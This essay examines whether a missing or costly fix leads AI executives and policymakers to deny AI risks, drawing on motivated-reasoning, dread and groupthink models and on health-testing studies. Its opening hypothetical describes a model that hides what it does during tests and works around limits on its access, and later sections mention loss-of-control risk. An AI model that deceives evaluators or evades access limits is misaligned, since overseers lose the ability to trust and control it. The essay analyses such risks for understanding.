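# How the availability of fixes affects whether decision makers acknowledge AI risks

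## What does it mean to say that a missing fix leads people to deny a risk?

People often seem less willing to admit a danger when they have no remedy for it, or only an expensive or unwelcome one. Psychologists have studied versions of this idea in health, climate and crime. It matters for artificial intelligence because a fairly small group of company executives, researchers and officials decides how to build and regulate the most capable systems, and several of the dangers they discuss have no proven remedy. If the idea holds for them, the best way to persuade them that a danger is serious might be to offer a fix, meaning any technical measure, rule or agreement that would lower the chance or the size of the harm. This is hard to test, partly because "denying a risk" can mean several things.

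Suppose an executive at a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, reads her safety team's evidence in three memos, each as if she had not seen the others. The memos differ only on the last page. Her team has found that the newest model sometimes hides what it is doing in tests and works around limits on its access. The team estimates a 20% chance that such models will cause a serious accident within five years if nobody does anything further. The no-fix memo ends with a statement that nobody knows how to correct the behaviour. The strict-rule memo ends with a proposed law against training any stronger model until outside inspectors approve, which would set her company back a year. The easy-measure memo ends with a monitoring program that engineers could install within weeks.

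Suppose she calls the danger speculative after the no-fix and costly-rule memos, and real after the cheap-measure memo. The evidence was the same each time, so the last page changed her answer. It is much less clear whether it changed her belief about the danger or something else, such as her willingness to acknowledge it.

### Missing, unwelcome or out of reach

The no-fix memo and the costly-rule memo are both bad news for her, but for different reasons. When no fix exists, believing the memo brings her dread and little she can use. When a fix exists but she dislikes it, she has a reason to doubt the memo, because a more serious danger strengthens the case for a law she does not want. Psychologists call this kind of doubt solution aversion and have run separate experiments on it. She might also welcome a fix but be unable to carry it out. She could think the inspection law wise but have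 no power to pass it, and if her company held back alone, its rivals might overtake it.

Health psychologists distinguish these obstacles. In *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field*, Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016) summarise the factors identified by protection motivation theory, an account of how people respond to warnings: whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy), whether the person is able to do it (self-efficacy), and what the person would have to give up to do it. The same fix can fail for different reasons for different people. The inspection law would require the executive to give up too much, while an engineer on her staff who would like it to pass is unable to bring it about.

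AI risks with no fix at all are probably rarer than they look, because a company can almost always decline to build a system, and that counts as a fix. Someone who calls a danger unsolved may only mean that nobody knows how to go ahead safely. The company can still hold back, but doing so is unwelcome, or does little unless others hold back too.

### Belief, speech, priority and action

The executive's reaction has at least four parts. Her private belief is how probable she thinks the risk is, whether or not she says so. Acknowledgement is saying openly that the risk is real and serious. Priority is how she ranks it against other demands on her time and budget, and action is what she does about it.

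Her beliefs, statements and actions can each change without the others changing. She may believe the 20% figure and keep quiet on her lawyers' advice, or call the danger grave because regulators expect to hear it. She may install the monitoring program because a large customer insists, while thinking the danger is small. She may also speak up after the cheap-measure memo only because she can now say what her company is doing about the danger, even though her belief about it hasn't changed.

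Surveys on other hazards suggest how wide these gaps can be. *Risk Perceptions and Their Relation to Risk Behavior* (Brewer, Weinstein and colleagues, 2004) followed 745 homeowners in three American counties with high rates of Lyme disease, starting just after a vaccine came on the market. Of those who thought they would probably catch the disease without the vaccine, 10% had taken at least one dose about 18 months later, against 2% of those who thought it unlikely. Belief clearly mattered, but nine in ten of those who felt at risk did not take the vaccine.

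People can also be fairly concerned about a risk but give it low priority and almost no attention. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,169 people in Germany and Greece about the radio waves from mobile phones and masts, which have no established health risks. Among those who seldom thought about the subject, 23% of Greeks and 4% of Germans still scored high on worry about it. The survey measured worry, which is not quite the same as a probability estimate.

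### What a sensible reader of the memos would believe

To say that the executive is in denial, we need a standard for what she ought to believe. It helps to distinguish two probabilities. Her conditional risk belief is the probability she gives to the harm if nobody does anything further to prevent it. Her overall risk belief is the probability she gives after allowing for the fixes she expects people to use. Reading about the fix on the last page should not change her conditional belief, which should stay at 20% if she trusts her team, because the offer of a fix does not alter what the model would do without one. It should lower her overall belief, by an amount that depends on how well the fix works and how likely people are to adopt it.

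Write *p* for the conditional risk, *e* for the share of that risk the fix would remove, and *a* for the chance of adoption. Then:

overall risk = *p* × (1 − *a* × *e*)

Suppose the monitoring program would halve the risk and she thinks it has a 60% chance of being adopted. She then sees a 60% chance of facing a 10% risk and a 40% chance of facing the full 20%, so her estimate of the overall risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%. If the inspection law would also halve the risk but had only a 10% chance of passing, her estimate would be 19% after the costly-rule memo and 20% after the no-fix memo.

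So a sensible executive gives her highest overall figure when there is no fix. Denial lowers that figure, and the two effects can mask each other in a survey. Suppose a researcher asks only "how likely is this harm?" and two executives both answer 14%. One accepts the 20% figure and expects the monitoring program to lower the risk. The other expects no fix but has discounted the evidence and settled on 14%. Brewer and colleagues describe the same problem with two women who both call their Lyme risk low, one because she plans to use tick repellent, the other because she doesn't know that infected ticks live in her neighbourhood. The researchers address this by stating the condition in the question, with a phrase such as "If you don't change any Lyme related behaviors".

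The homeowners in their study also show how people can lower their estimate of a risk without being in denial. Those who took the vaccine had at first felt more at risk than the rest. By the second interview, 22% of them still expected to catch Lyme disease, compared with 40% of the unvaccinated. The vaccine was about 80% effective, so they had good reason to lower their estimate. A researcher who saw only the second round of answers might have wrongly concluded that feeling at risk discourages vaccination. An AI executive who rates a danger lower after her company installs safeguards may likewise be responding to a real drop in risk.

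*The Precipice Revisited*, Ord's review of how the largest threats to humanity have changed, distinguishes two ways an estimate of risk can fall. The worst climate outcomes now look less likely partly because people cut emissions below the path they would otherwise have taken, and partly because scientists narrowed the probable warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5 to 4.5 degrees to 2.5 to 4 degrees. Cutting emissions lowered the risk itself, while the narrower range revised the estimate of a risk that already existed. People deny a risk, in the strict sense, when they respond to an unwelcome remedy, or the lack of one, as if they had discovered that the danger is small.

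However, telling people about a fix often also tells them about the hazard. Boehmert and colleagues gave 1,717 Australians different messages about the electromagnetic fields (EMF) from mobile phones. Some read advice such as using a headset, and others also read an explanation of why the advice works. The explanation raised people's rating of the danger "without using any precautionary measures" by about a third of a standard deviation, but it did not significantly change their rating when the question didn't mention precautions. Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues later found that the advice alone raised the "no precautions" rating from 3.90 to 4.26 on a seven-point scale, without significantly increasing worry.

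A fix may make danger easier to admit, but this result has other possible explanations. The Australian explanation also taught people that their own phone exposes them to more radiation than the masts do, which is a fair reason to rate an unprotected phone call as riskier. It was also by far the longest of the texts. Readers may also take official advice as a hint that officials are worried. The executive could similarly reason that if competent engineers bothered to build a monitor for this behaviour, the behaviour is probably real. The conditional belief should stay fixed only if the last page contains no new information about the hazard itself.

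Priority is different, because it depends on how much risk a given effort removes. If the executive could raise the chance of adoption from 60% to 80%, she would cut the overall risk from 14% to 12%. The same effort put into a danger with no fix would not reduce the risk directly, though it might support research towards a fix. She can therefore rank a fixable danger above an equally likely unfixable one without denying either risk, but a colleague who saw only her ranking could easily mistake it for denial.

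### How people talk themselves out of a risk

If the last page does shift her conditional belief without good reason, the usual explanation is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. The classic account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), distinguishes the wish to be accurate from the wish to arrive at a particular answer. People with a favoured answer search their memory for facts and rules that support it, without noticing how selective the search is, and try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer. Because they still need that case, Kunda writes, they believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits".

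In one of her own experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the health risks as serious. Men showed no such pattern. Much of the older evidence could be explained by prior beliefs, since smokers who doubted a report on smoking may just have already thought smoking was fairly safe. Male coffee drinkers presumably had the same prior beliefs about caffeine as female coffee drinkers, but the article did not threaten them. In a later caffeine study by Sherman and Kunda, threatened readers rated the research methods as less sound, but they could still distinguish the stronger parts of the method from the weaker ones.

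These studies varied what the reader stood to lose but not the remedy. Heavy caffeine drinkers could fix the problem by drinking less coffee, but presumably disliked that option. The studies therefore bear most directly on the costly-rule memo and provide little evidence about the no-fix one.

Kunda's account also suggests that the executive would deny the risk by finding reasons to doubt the evidence, not by announcing that the model is safe. She would point out that the tests were artificial, that there were few of them, and that the safety team has raised false alarms before. These objections might all be true, but she would not have raised them if the memo had ended with the cheap measure. Strong evidence would leave her less room to do this.

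### The AI risks and the people who judge them

How much room there is depends on which AI risk she is reading about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, covers malicious use, malfunctions and harms to society at large, such as lost jobs. Malicious use, or misuse, includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. The report counts loss of control as a malfunction, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, whose contributors include Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, adds a category of catastrophic and existential risks, "potentially threatening humanity's long-term survival", with human extinction as the extreme case.

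The international experts judge that the evidence is robust for some present harms, such as those from cyberattacks and AI-generated media, but that the evidence for risks that depend on future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Those future risks probably also have the fewest ready fixes. An executive who accepts the danger of cyberattacks but doubts the danger of losing control of AI may therefore be responding to weaker evidence, to a missing fix, or to both, and her statements alone are not enough to tell which.

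The most important decision makers here are the executives and staff of frontier labs and the policymakers who could regulate them. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 employees of the leading labs, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Deliberately slowing development so that safety work and oversight can keep up is called pacing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the statement, according to *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The signers acknowledged a risk and, in the same statement, asked for a fix that they could not supply alone. Perhaps the prospect of a fix made them more willing to speak, or perhaps they had believed in the danger for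 years and had only lacked a statement to sign.

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early, they may lock in rules that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave the public exposed. An official who sets a risk aside for now could be denying it because no workable policy is available. The official could also accept that the risk is real but doubt that anyone yet knows enough to write a good rule.

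## Why would anyone discount a risk because nothing can be done about it?

In textbook economics, nobody would. Beliefs matter only because they guide decisions, so accurate information can help a person but can't hurt her, since she can ignore whatever she can't use. In this model, an executive whose safety team reports a 20% chance of a serious accident and no known way to prevent it would accept the estimate and continue her work.

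Since the early 1980s, some economists have dropped part of this account. They allow people to care about their beliefs directly, because expecting something bad is unpleasant in itself. The executive feels dread now, whether or not the accident ever happens, and she can reduce it by coming to believe that the accident is unlikely. In doing so, she risks making a bad decision based on a wrong belief. When no fix exists, there may be no decision to get wrong, so she can feel better without taking that risk.

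### Workers who come to believe their job is safe

The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens published an early model of this kind in 1982, about workers in dangerous industries. A worker chooses between a safe job and a hazardous one that pays more. She knows the true risk and takes the hazardous job, for which nobody sells safety equipment yet. Once she starts, fear makes her days worse and there is nothing she can do about the danger, so she comes to believe that the job is safe. Later, equipment that is well worth its price comes on the market, but she doesn't buy it because she no longer thinks she needs protection. According to a summary by FEE, an American free-market foundation, Akerlof and Dickens concluded from this that safety legislation can require equipment that workers have persuaded themselves they don't need.

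The worker may even choose an industry knowing that she will later distort her beliefs about its hazards and perhaps not invest in safety, as Brunnermeier and Parker describe in *Optimal Expectations* (2005).

Dickens (1986), in *Crime and Punishment Again*, applied the same ideas to crime. He assumes that people can change their beliefs, that they feel bad when they are not sure enough of a decision they have made, and that the belief they settle on in the first period stays with them in the second. Without the last assumption, denial would do no harm, because the worker could think the job safe while there was no safety equipment and then see the danger once the equipment went on sale. Dickens argues that a belief has to be very general to justify what someone does in ordinary circumstances, so it will probably carry over to unusual ones.

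He describes experiments with children that fit this. The experimenters told the children not to play with an attractive toy, and threatened some with severe punishment and others with mild punishment. Several weeks later they withdrew the threat and put the children back in the room with the toy. The children who had faced the severe threat were more likely to play with it. The usual interpretation is that the mildly threatened children had needed another reason to stay away, so they had decided the toy wasn't much good, and they still thought so weeks later. This is some evidence that comfortable beliefs outlast the situation that produced them, although giving up a toy is very different from ignoring a lethal hazard.

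If such beliefs last, the timing of a fix matters. An executive who has spent years calling a danger speculative because nobody could do anything about it may turn down a good monitoring program when her engineers build one. She might have accepted the same program if it had been available when she first learned of the danger.

However, real workers seem less deluded than the ones in the model. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a study of 496 workers in which 24% of those in the safest industries considered their jobs dangerous, and the share rose with the injury rate. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984) cites Viscusi's earlier finding that workers perceived more risk in industries that were actually riskier, and that workers who saw a risk earned extra pay for bearing it. The extra pay is consistent with Akerlof and Dickens's model, in which workers know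 the risk when they take the job. The awareness of people already in the job counts against the model, though workers could rank industries correctly and still underrate the danger in all of them. A proper test would ask the same workers how dangerous the job is before and after they took it.

### A small model of dread

A numerical example shows how a fix can change what someone believes. Suppose the executive faces a 0.2 risk of losing 100, in whatever unit she uses to weigh money, reputation and everything else, so her expected loss is 20. Dread adds a loss of 20 times the risk she believes remains, which is 4 if she accepts the evidence and 0 if she convinces herself that there is no risk. If she denies the danger, she also won't pay for a fix. Consciously or not, she adopts the belief that gives her the smaller total loss.

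| What is on offer | Cost of accepting the evidence | Cost of denying it |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | 20 loss + 4 dread = 24 | 20 |
| A fix that halves the risk, at a price of 4 | 4 price + 10 loss + 2 dread = 16 | 20 |
| A fix that halves the risk, at a price of 9 | 9 price + 10 loss + 2 dread = 21 | 20 |

With no fix available, she denies the danger. A cheap fix changes her mind because accepting the evidence now benefits her. When the price rises to 9, above her break-even price of 8, she returns to denial, even though the fix is still worth buying on ordinary accounting because it removes 10 of expected loss. The same mechanism therefore produces denial both when a danger has no fix and when the fix costs too much.

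How well the fix works also matters. With these numbers, she stays in denial even if the fix is free, unless it removes more than a sixth of the risk, because acknowledging the risk would still mean dreading what remains.

The model also reproduces the late-fix problem. If she came to deny the risk when there was no fix, and her belief doesn't change, she will see no value in a new fix. Her loss then stays at 20 when she could have reduced it to 16.

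This result depends mostly on assuming that she can set her belief to zero just by wanting to, and that denial does no damage when there is no fix. Her expected loss is then 20 whatever she believes, so even slight dread is enough to make her deny the risk. If denial also made her more reckless, for example by leading her to release the model more widely, her expected loss might rise to 25. She would then do better to accept the evidence, for a total of 24 with dread included. This limits how well the example applies to AI, because a leader who denies the danger will presumably be less cautious.

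The model does not fully explain solution aversion either, because in it a costly fix never makes denial more tempting than having no fix. The executive can accept the evidence and decline to buy the fix. At a price of 15, accepting and buying would cost her 27, but accepting without buying would still cost 24, the same as before anyone offered the fix. A costly fix can strengthen her motive for denial only if accepting the evidence makes the fix hard to refuse. This is probably true of the inspection law in the costly-rule memo, since legislators could impose it on her. Accepting the evidence would then cost her 27 instead of 24, giving her a stronger motive for denial than if nobody had proposed a law.

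### Beliefs that shift only a little

The executive in the table either accepts the evidence completely or rejects it completely. Brunnermeier and Parker let people shade their beliefs by any amount. They assume that a person holds the beliefs that maximize her average well-being over time, counting both how she feels about the future and what actually happens to her. These beliefs are usually somewhat optimistic. Even slight optimism makes her feel better about the future, and it changes her decisions only slightly. A small departure from the best decision does almost no harm, much as one step from the top of a rounded hill loses hardly any height.

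Shading also changes the result for the cheap fix. The executive does not need to believe the full 20%, because a belief of about 7% is enough to justify spending 4 on the fix. Her total cost is then just under 15, compared with 16 if she is completely honest. So an affordable fix would raise her conditional risk belief from zero to about 7%, still well short of what the evidence supports.

Brunnermeier and Parker expect people to be more accurate when mistakes would harm them more, and they cite the very accurate predictions of weather forecasters and the people who set published gambling odds. When nothing depends on a belief, nothing in their basic model limits optimism. They acknowledge this and suggest that a fuller version could penalise beliefs that differ too much from the facts.

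An optimistic person may also believe that the problem will resolve itself. *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* uses the same framework to describe a person who dislikes effort and comes to believe that chance will produce exactly what his effort would have. He therefore does nothing, and on average he ends up worse off than he expected. An AI executive might similarly come to believe that models will become safer on their own as they improve.

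### When other people's denial makes things worse

The example of the executive and her memo considered one person alone. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) studies a group working on a joint project, whose members all see the same news about it. After bad news, each member either faces it or explains it away, then decides whether to keep going. Her result depends partly on her own choice and partly on everyone else's, and she feels hope or dread about it while she waits. Bénabou deliberately leaves out the usual explanations of herd behaviour, so nobody has private information that others could infer from her actions, and nobody's effort makes another person's more productive.

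Whether people face bad news depends on whether colleagues who carry on despite it help or hurt them. Some projects are still worth pursuing in bad times. Bénabou's example is a bank whose staff issue ordinary mortgages, which generally remain profitable in a mild recession. A colleague's blind optimism then improves an employee's prospects, which makes the news less painful and easier to face. In a high-stakes project, carrying on does damage. The more an employee's colleagues ignore the warning signs, the worse her future looks and the more she gains by ignoring them too. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

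In an example with invented numbers, the project brings each member a gain of 10 in good times and a loss of 10 in bad times if everyone carries on. Half of that gain or loss comes from her own choice and half from the choices of the others. Carrying on takes 1 unit of effort, and each unit of gain or loss she expects gives her half a unit of hope or dread. Good news comes 90% of the time, but in this case the news is bad.

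If the others accept the bad news, they stop. If she accepts it and stops too, she gets 0. If she denies it, she carries on alone, spends 1 on effort, loses 5 and gains 5 from false hope, for a total of −1, so she is better off accepting the news.

If the others deny it, they carry on, and she loses 5 whatever she does. Facing the facts adds 2.5 of dread, for a total of −7.5. Denying them takes 1 in effort and raises her losses to 10. But it also gives her hope worth 4, for a total of −7, so she is now better off in denial. The hope is worth a little less than before because someone who habitually denies bad news can't fully trust her own good news.

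The same people with the same evidence can therefore all become realists, who get 0 each, or all become deniers, who get −7 each. No one in either group gains by changing her mind alone. If a person's result depended only on her own choice, denial would leave her at −6 at best, so she would always accept the evidence.

Bénabou concludes that groupthink matters most in close groups whose members share a common fate and have few ways out. People can be stuck because they have specialised skills, a company pension or a professional reputation to protect, or because nobody can escape the problem, as with global warming. He expects groupthink to be a particular problem with new and complex technologies that are usually profitable but carry a small chance of disaster. Worse news can make a group realistic again, because it makes each member's own mistakes more damaging. But in a closely tied group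 it also increases the harm that the others are doing, which can push realistic members into denial.

Denial tends to spread from the top down. A manager who loses touch with reality can cause her workers to lose their jobs, while an overly enthusiastic worker does the manager little harm. The workers' beliefs therefore depend heavily on how the manager handles bad news, much more than her beliefs depend on theirs. If this is right, an AI company's staff would tend to adopt their executives' realism or denial.

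People refuse to listen to dissenters for a related reason. Once they have put their effort into the project, they can no longer do anything about the bad news, so being reminded of it can only spoil their hopes. Before they start, though, the same people would want protections for whistleblowers and free speech, because they have less to gain from burying bad news if they know it will resurface anyway.

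The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Bénabou writes that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a firm or market, and he relies on case studies and financial data. Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never sold, although they could have at nearly any point. Managers who worked in mortgage securitisation were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. These managers presumably did not know that a crash was coming, but they may simply have absorbed the optimism of their trade rather than avoided a frightening thought.

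### What this predicts for competing firms

Competition often works against shared delusions. When rivals produce too much, prices fall, and a firm has less reason to expand too. Bénabou shows that denial can still spread if firms have sunk money into assets they can't easily sell. Every rival that keeps investing increases the eventual loss on those assets, and a firm that accepts the bad news has to acknowledge the whole loss at once.

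Among companies developing a dangerous technology, whether denial spreads depends on who an accident would harm. If a careless company would harm only itself and its customers, its rivals lose little and may even gain business, so its denial gives them no reason to deny the risk too. If the accident would harm everyone, each company's prospects get worse as the others continue developing the technology, and denial spreads. In that case, the theory predicts that companies with similar evidence will tend to be realistic together or in denial together. It also predicts more denial at companies with large sunk investments and no other business to fall back on.

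A fix that one company can adopt alone may not change many minds in this situation. Suppose one company's restraint would remove only a tenth of the shared risk. In the dread model, its chief executive would lose 21.6 by accepting the evidence, even if the restraint itself involved no loss, but only 20 by denying it. An agreement that bound all the companies and halved the risk would reduce her loss from accepting the evidence to 16, including 4 from the agreement itself. Her acceptance alone would not bring about such an agreement, so she would need some confidence that the others would join.

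AI companies may also race while believing that the danger is real, because each concludes that stopping alone would achieve little. The race would look much the same from outside if their leaders denied the danger, so racing is weak evidence about what those leaders believe.

### Reasons to doubt the theory

Most people would say they can't choose what to believe, and they are surely right about conscious choices. Dickens agrees that the reaction is unconscious, but argues that unconscious reactions can still serve a purpose and take consequences into account. If these reactions are short-sighted instead, his crime model suggests that self-deception may be more common, because people can no longer keep a belief that is uncomfortable but useful.

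A more serious limit is that people need some plausible case for what they want to believe, as Kunda argued. Suppose the evidence is too strong for the executive to convince herself that the risk is below 10%. With no fix, she still prefers believing 10% to believing 20%, since her expected loss and dread total 22 instead of 24. But if a cheap fix appears later, she will buy it, because at 10% it would reduce her expected loss and dread by 6 for a price of 4. People are therefore likely to stay in denial after a cheap fix appears only if the evidence is fairly weak. This makes such denial more plausible for AI dangers that depend on future capabilities than for harms that are already happening.

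Dread can also make people more vigilant. A frightened executive might pay for a search for a fix instead of ignoring the risk. In the dread model, accepting the evidence becomes the better choice once she thinks the cheap fix is more likely than not to be found, so a credible research programme might have some of the same effect as an actual fix. Bénabou also mentions that people who mind disappointment more than they enjoy hope may prefer to expect the worst, in which case his model would predict a collective "defensive pessimism". He considers this less relevant in practice, especially when people wait a long time for the outcome.

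Inattention explains much of the same behaviour without any motive. In a 2005 review of research on workplace injuries, Seabury and colleagues describe construction workers who commonly underestimated the risks of their routine tasks and overestimated those of tasks they seldom did. Railway workers who coupled and uncoupled train cars similarly overestimated the risks of tasks with a dangerous reputation. The workers may just have grown used to the everyday dangers. An executive could likewise have a vague, low estimate of an unfixable danger because she has never had a practical reason to study it.

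The two explanations predict different reactions when she has to read the evidence closely. If she had only been inattentive, her estimate should move towards her team's 20%. If she is in denial, she is likely to look for faults in the evidence, or even pay to avoid seeing it, as some laboratory subjects have done with bad news about themselves. Raising her personal stake in a danger she can't affect should also help to distinguish the explanations, because an inattentive executive would have more reason to look into the danger, while one who is avoiding dread would have more reason to look away.

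## Do people avoid or bend bad news more when nothing can be done?

An executive who dreads a memo about a risk with no fix can leave it unread, or she can read it and persuade herself that the danger is smaller than the evidence suggests. Psychologists call the first response information avoidance, which means choosing not to learn something free and relevant because it may be unpleasant. Health experiments suggest that people are more likely to avoid information when they think nothing can be done. It is less clear that they also misjudge bad news more, because the main studies of misjudgement looked at people who couldn't escape the threat and didn't compare them with people who had a fix.

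### Choosing whether to look

Most people say they want to know about their health, their finances and what others think of them. When researchers gave 380 people scenarios on these topics, a minority, which Scientific American describes as substantial, strongly preferred not to find out.

Erica Dawson, Kenneth Savitsky and David Dunning tested whether people avoid learning about a health risk more when there is no treatment. They told participants they were at risk of alopecia areata, a condition that can cause hair loss but is otherwise harmless. Some heard that it was severe and untreatable, others that it was treatable. According to Pharmaceutical Business Review, the "untreatable" group were less likely to ask for a conclusive genetic test and less likely to volunteer for a later study of the disease. They also avoided a brochure about it that they could have read in private. In HealthDay's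 *People Shun Help for Illnesses They View as 'Untreatable'* (2006), Dawson advised doctors to discuss treatment with people who are still deciding whether to take a test, not only with those already diagnosed. Neither article gives the number of participants or the size of the differences, so the experiment is evidence that treatability matters, but we can't tell how much from these reports.

Women made a similar choice about a more serious disease in two studies by Melnyk and Shepperd, in *Avoiding Risk Information About Breast Cancer*. After filling in a health questionnaire, some women read a brochure about causes of breast cancer that a woman can control, some read about causes she can't control, and some read nothing. The researchers then offered each woman an estimate of her own lifetime risk. Those who had read about controllable causes avoided the estimate less than either of the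 other groups. The difference between them and the women who read nothing suggests that the prospect of control made women more willing to learn their risk, and not just that the brochure about uncontrollable causes put its readers off.

However, dread may not explain these results. Even people who felt none would want a test more if its result could lead to treatment, because the test would be more useful. The private brochure is slightly better evidence of dread, since reading it took little effort, but some participants may have seen no point in learning about an untreatable disease. A stronger experiment would pay people to look at the information, because uselessness could not explain why someone turned down the money.

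Other experiments suggest that dread does play a part. *The Psychology of Health Screening*, a press release from the Association for Psychological Science (2011), describes research by Jennifer Howell and James Shepperd using an invented disease, "TAA deficiency", which supposedly affects one adult in five and can cause early death. Participants could learn their lifetime risk of it or choose not to know. Those who first thought about what they valued most were less likely to avoid screening results, even if a bad result could mean onerous treatment. Thinking about one's values doesn't make a test more useful, so it presumably worked by making the threat easier to bear. Offering a fix is therefore not the only way to get people to look at possible bad news.

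### Living at risk of Huntington's disease

People's answers about a hypothetical test are a poor guide to what they do. Medical Xpress' *Most consumers want predictive tests to learn if a disease is in* (2011) described a national survey in which roughly 76% said they would take a test to find out whether they would later develop Alzheimer's disease, breast or prostate cancer, or arthritis. On average, they said they would pay $300 to $600.

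Huntington's disease is a real example. It gradually destroys a person's control of movement and ability to think, usually from early middle age, and it has no cure. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and since 1993 a blood test has been able to show with certainty whether they did. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data on 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada, none of whom had taken the test when they joined. Over about ten years, only around 7% took it, and only 5% took it before showing any signs of the disease. The laboratory charged about $200 to $300 for the test.

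People at risk of diseases more treatable than Huntington's are more likely to get tested. Oster and colleagues cite testing rates of about 60% for breast and ovarian cancer and 40% for colon cancer among people with a family history. This fits the idea that a fix makes people more willing to look, but another possible reason is that a bad Huntington's result means certain illness, whereas a bad result for a cancer gene only raises the odds. Privacy may matter too, since many people at risk of Huntington's pay for the test themselves even though insurance would cover it, probably to keep the result from their insurers.

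Untested people were also far too optimistic when the disease began to show. Doctors examined them regularly but did not tell them the results. Among those with unmistakable signs of the disease, the average estimate of the chance of carrying the gene was 52%, and 11% said there was no chance. Across all levels of symptoms, people's estimates rose by only about 9 points for every 100-point rise in the actual risk.

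Some of them may simply not have noticed their symptoms. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* allows for this in its estimate of the actual risk. The title of a later paper, *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, suggests that the disease itself may make people less aware of what is happening to them. Oster and colleagues reply to a similar objection, that patients might be confused, by noting that confusion should not consistently lower estimates. Failing to notice symptoms would lower them, though. By their figures, someone in their early forties with no symptoms has a remaining risk of about 37%, because many carriers would have fallen ill by then. A 42-year-old who hasn't noticed any signs is therefore not being very optimistic if she says 40%. But failing to notice symptoms can't explain why people with obvious symptoms said they had no risk, since nobody in their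 early forties could reasonably give an estimate that low.

The researchers then compared how people planned their lives. In any given year, those who knew they had the gene were about 5 percentage points more likely to retire than those who knew they didn't, 16 points more likely to make a major financial change and 11 points more likely to change how they spent their leisure time. They were also more likely to divorce and, in a very small sample, to become pregnant. Uncertain people behaved like those who knew they didn't have the gene, although planning for a 50% risk should have put their behaviour about halfway between the two groups. Even people with more than a 90% chance of carrying the gene behaved this way, except that they retired somewhat more often.

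Oster and colleagues explain this with Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, in which people trade accuracy for pleasanter expectations. An untested person can hope that she is healthy, but a test would end that hope if she carries the gene. In return, she would be able to plan for the illness. As long as an untested person lives as if she were healthy, the model gives

value of testing = *p* × (*L* − *h*) − *c*

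where *p* is the chance that she has the gene, *L* is what she loses by planning for health and then falling ill, *h* is the value of the hope that a bad result would take away, and *c* is the cost of the test. Suppose *L* is 0.5, *h* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.12, on a scale where 1 is the difference between a healthy life and an ill one when the person has planned correctly for each. At a 50% risk the test is worth −0.02 and she declines it. At 70% it is worth 0.02 and she takes it. If hope matters more to her than good planning, so that *h* is larger than *L*, she never takes it at any risk, even if it is free.

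This fits another finding, that people were more likely to get tested as their symptoms got worse, even though the result could not lead to a cure. A treatment would make the test more valuable by giving carriers something useful to do and making a bad result less frightening. Oster and colleagues suggest that cutting the price may do little to help officials get more people tested, and that pointing out what people could do differently afterwards may do more.

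Nobody in the study had a cure, so we cannot tell from it whether a cure would have changed their beliefs. Some evidence suggests that people also act as if they expect good news when they have options. Women at risk of carrying a gene for breast and ovarian cancer can have their ovaries removed as a precaution. Untested women did so about as often as women who had tested negative, and much less often than women who had tested positive. Their choice may be sensible, because few people would want surgery before finding out whether they need it.

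Oster and colleagues say more people might take a test if it were inexact, because it would leave them some room for hope. Most tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models are inexact, so an executive may be fairly willing to look at the results and then misjudge them.

### Misjudging what one has seen

To measure misjudgement, researchers need to know the right answer and rule out that people failed to look. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) did this in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* using patterns on a screen. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam briefly saw a set of stripes and said whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a mild but painful electric shock a few seconds later, and in others a right tilt did. Participants' answers could not change whether the shock came, and they earned money for being right,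 so it was in their interest to report what they saw.

Participants correctly identified 72.3% of the safe patterns but only 68.6% of the ones that threatened a shock. Three online experiments with 1,054 people replaced the shock with a loss of money and found gaps of about 4, 8 and 17 percentage points. Averaged over all participants in the four experiments, people were right about 78% of the time when the pattern was safe and 70% when it was threatening. When no loss was possible, their accuracy fell between those two averages, which is consistent with people leaning towards the answer they prefer and not just becoming careless when afraid.

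Clearer evidence reduced the bias in all four experiments. With the shocks, the gap was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and 2 to 3 points for the easier ones. Paying people more to be accurate had much less effect. The researchers raised the reward as much as 200-fold, from £0.05 to £10. In the first three experiments, this made people slower and, by their own account, more focused, but no more accurate and no less biased. In the fourth, people had up to 40 seconds to decide whether a screen of 100 dots had more red or more blue ones, and they could get the right answer by counting. The higher reward reduced the bias among those who sometimes counted, and those who always counted showed little bias.

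This is a problem for the theory that people weigh the comfort of a belief against the consequences of being wrong. Engelmann and colleagues suggest instead that people bend their beliefs more or less automatically, as far as the evidence allows. If so, offering an executive a large bonus for judging risks correctly would improve her judgment only if it led her to get clearer evidence.

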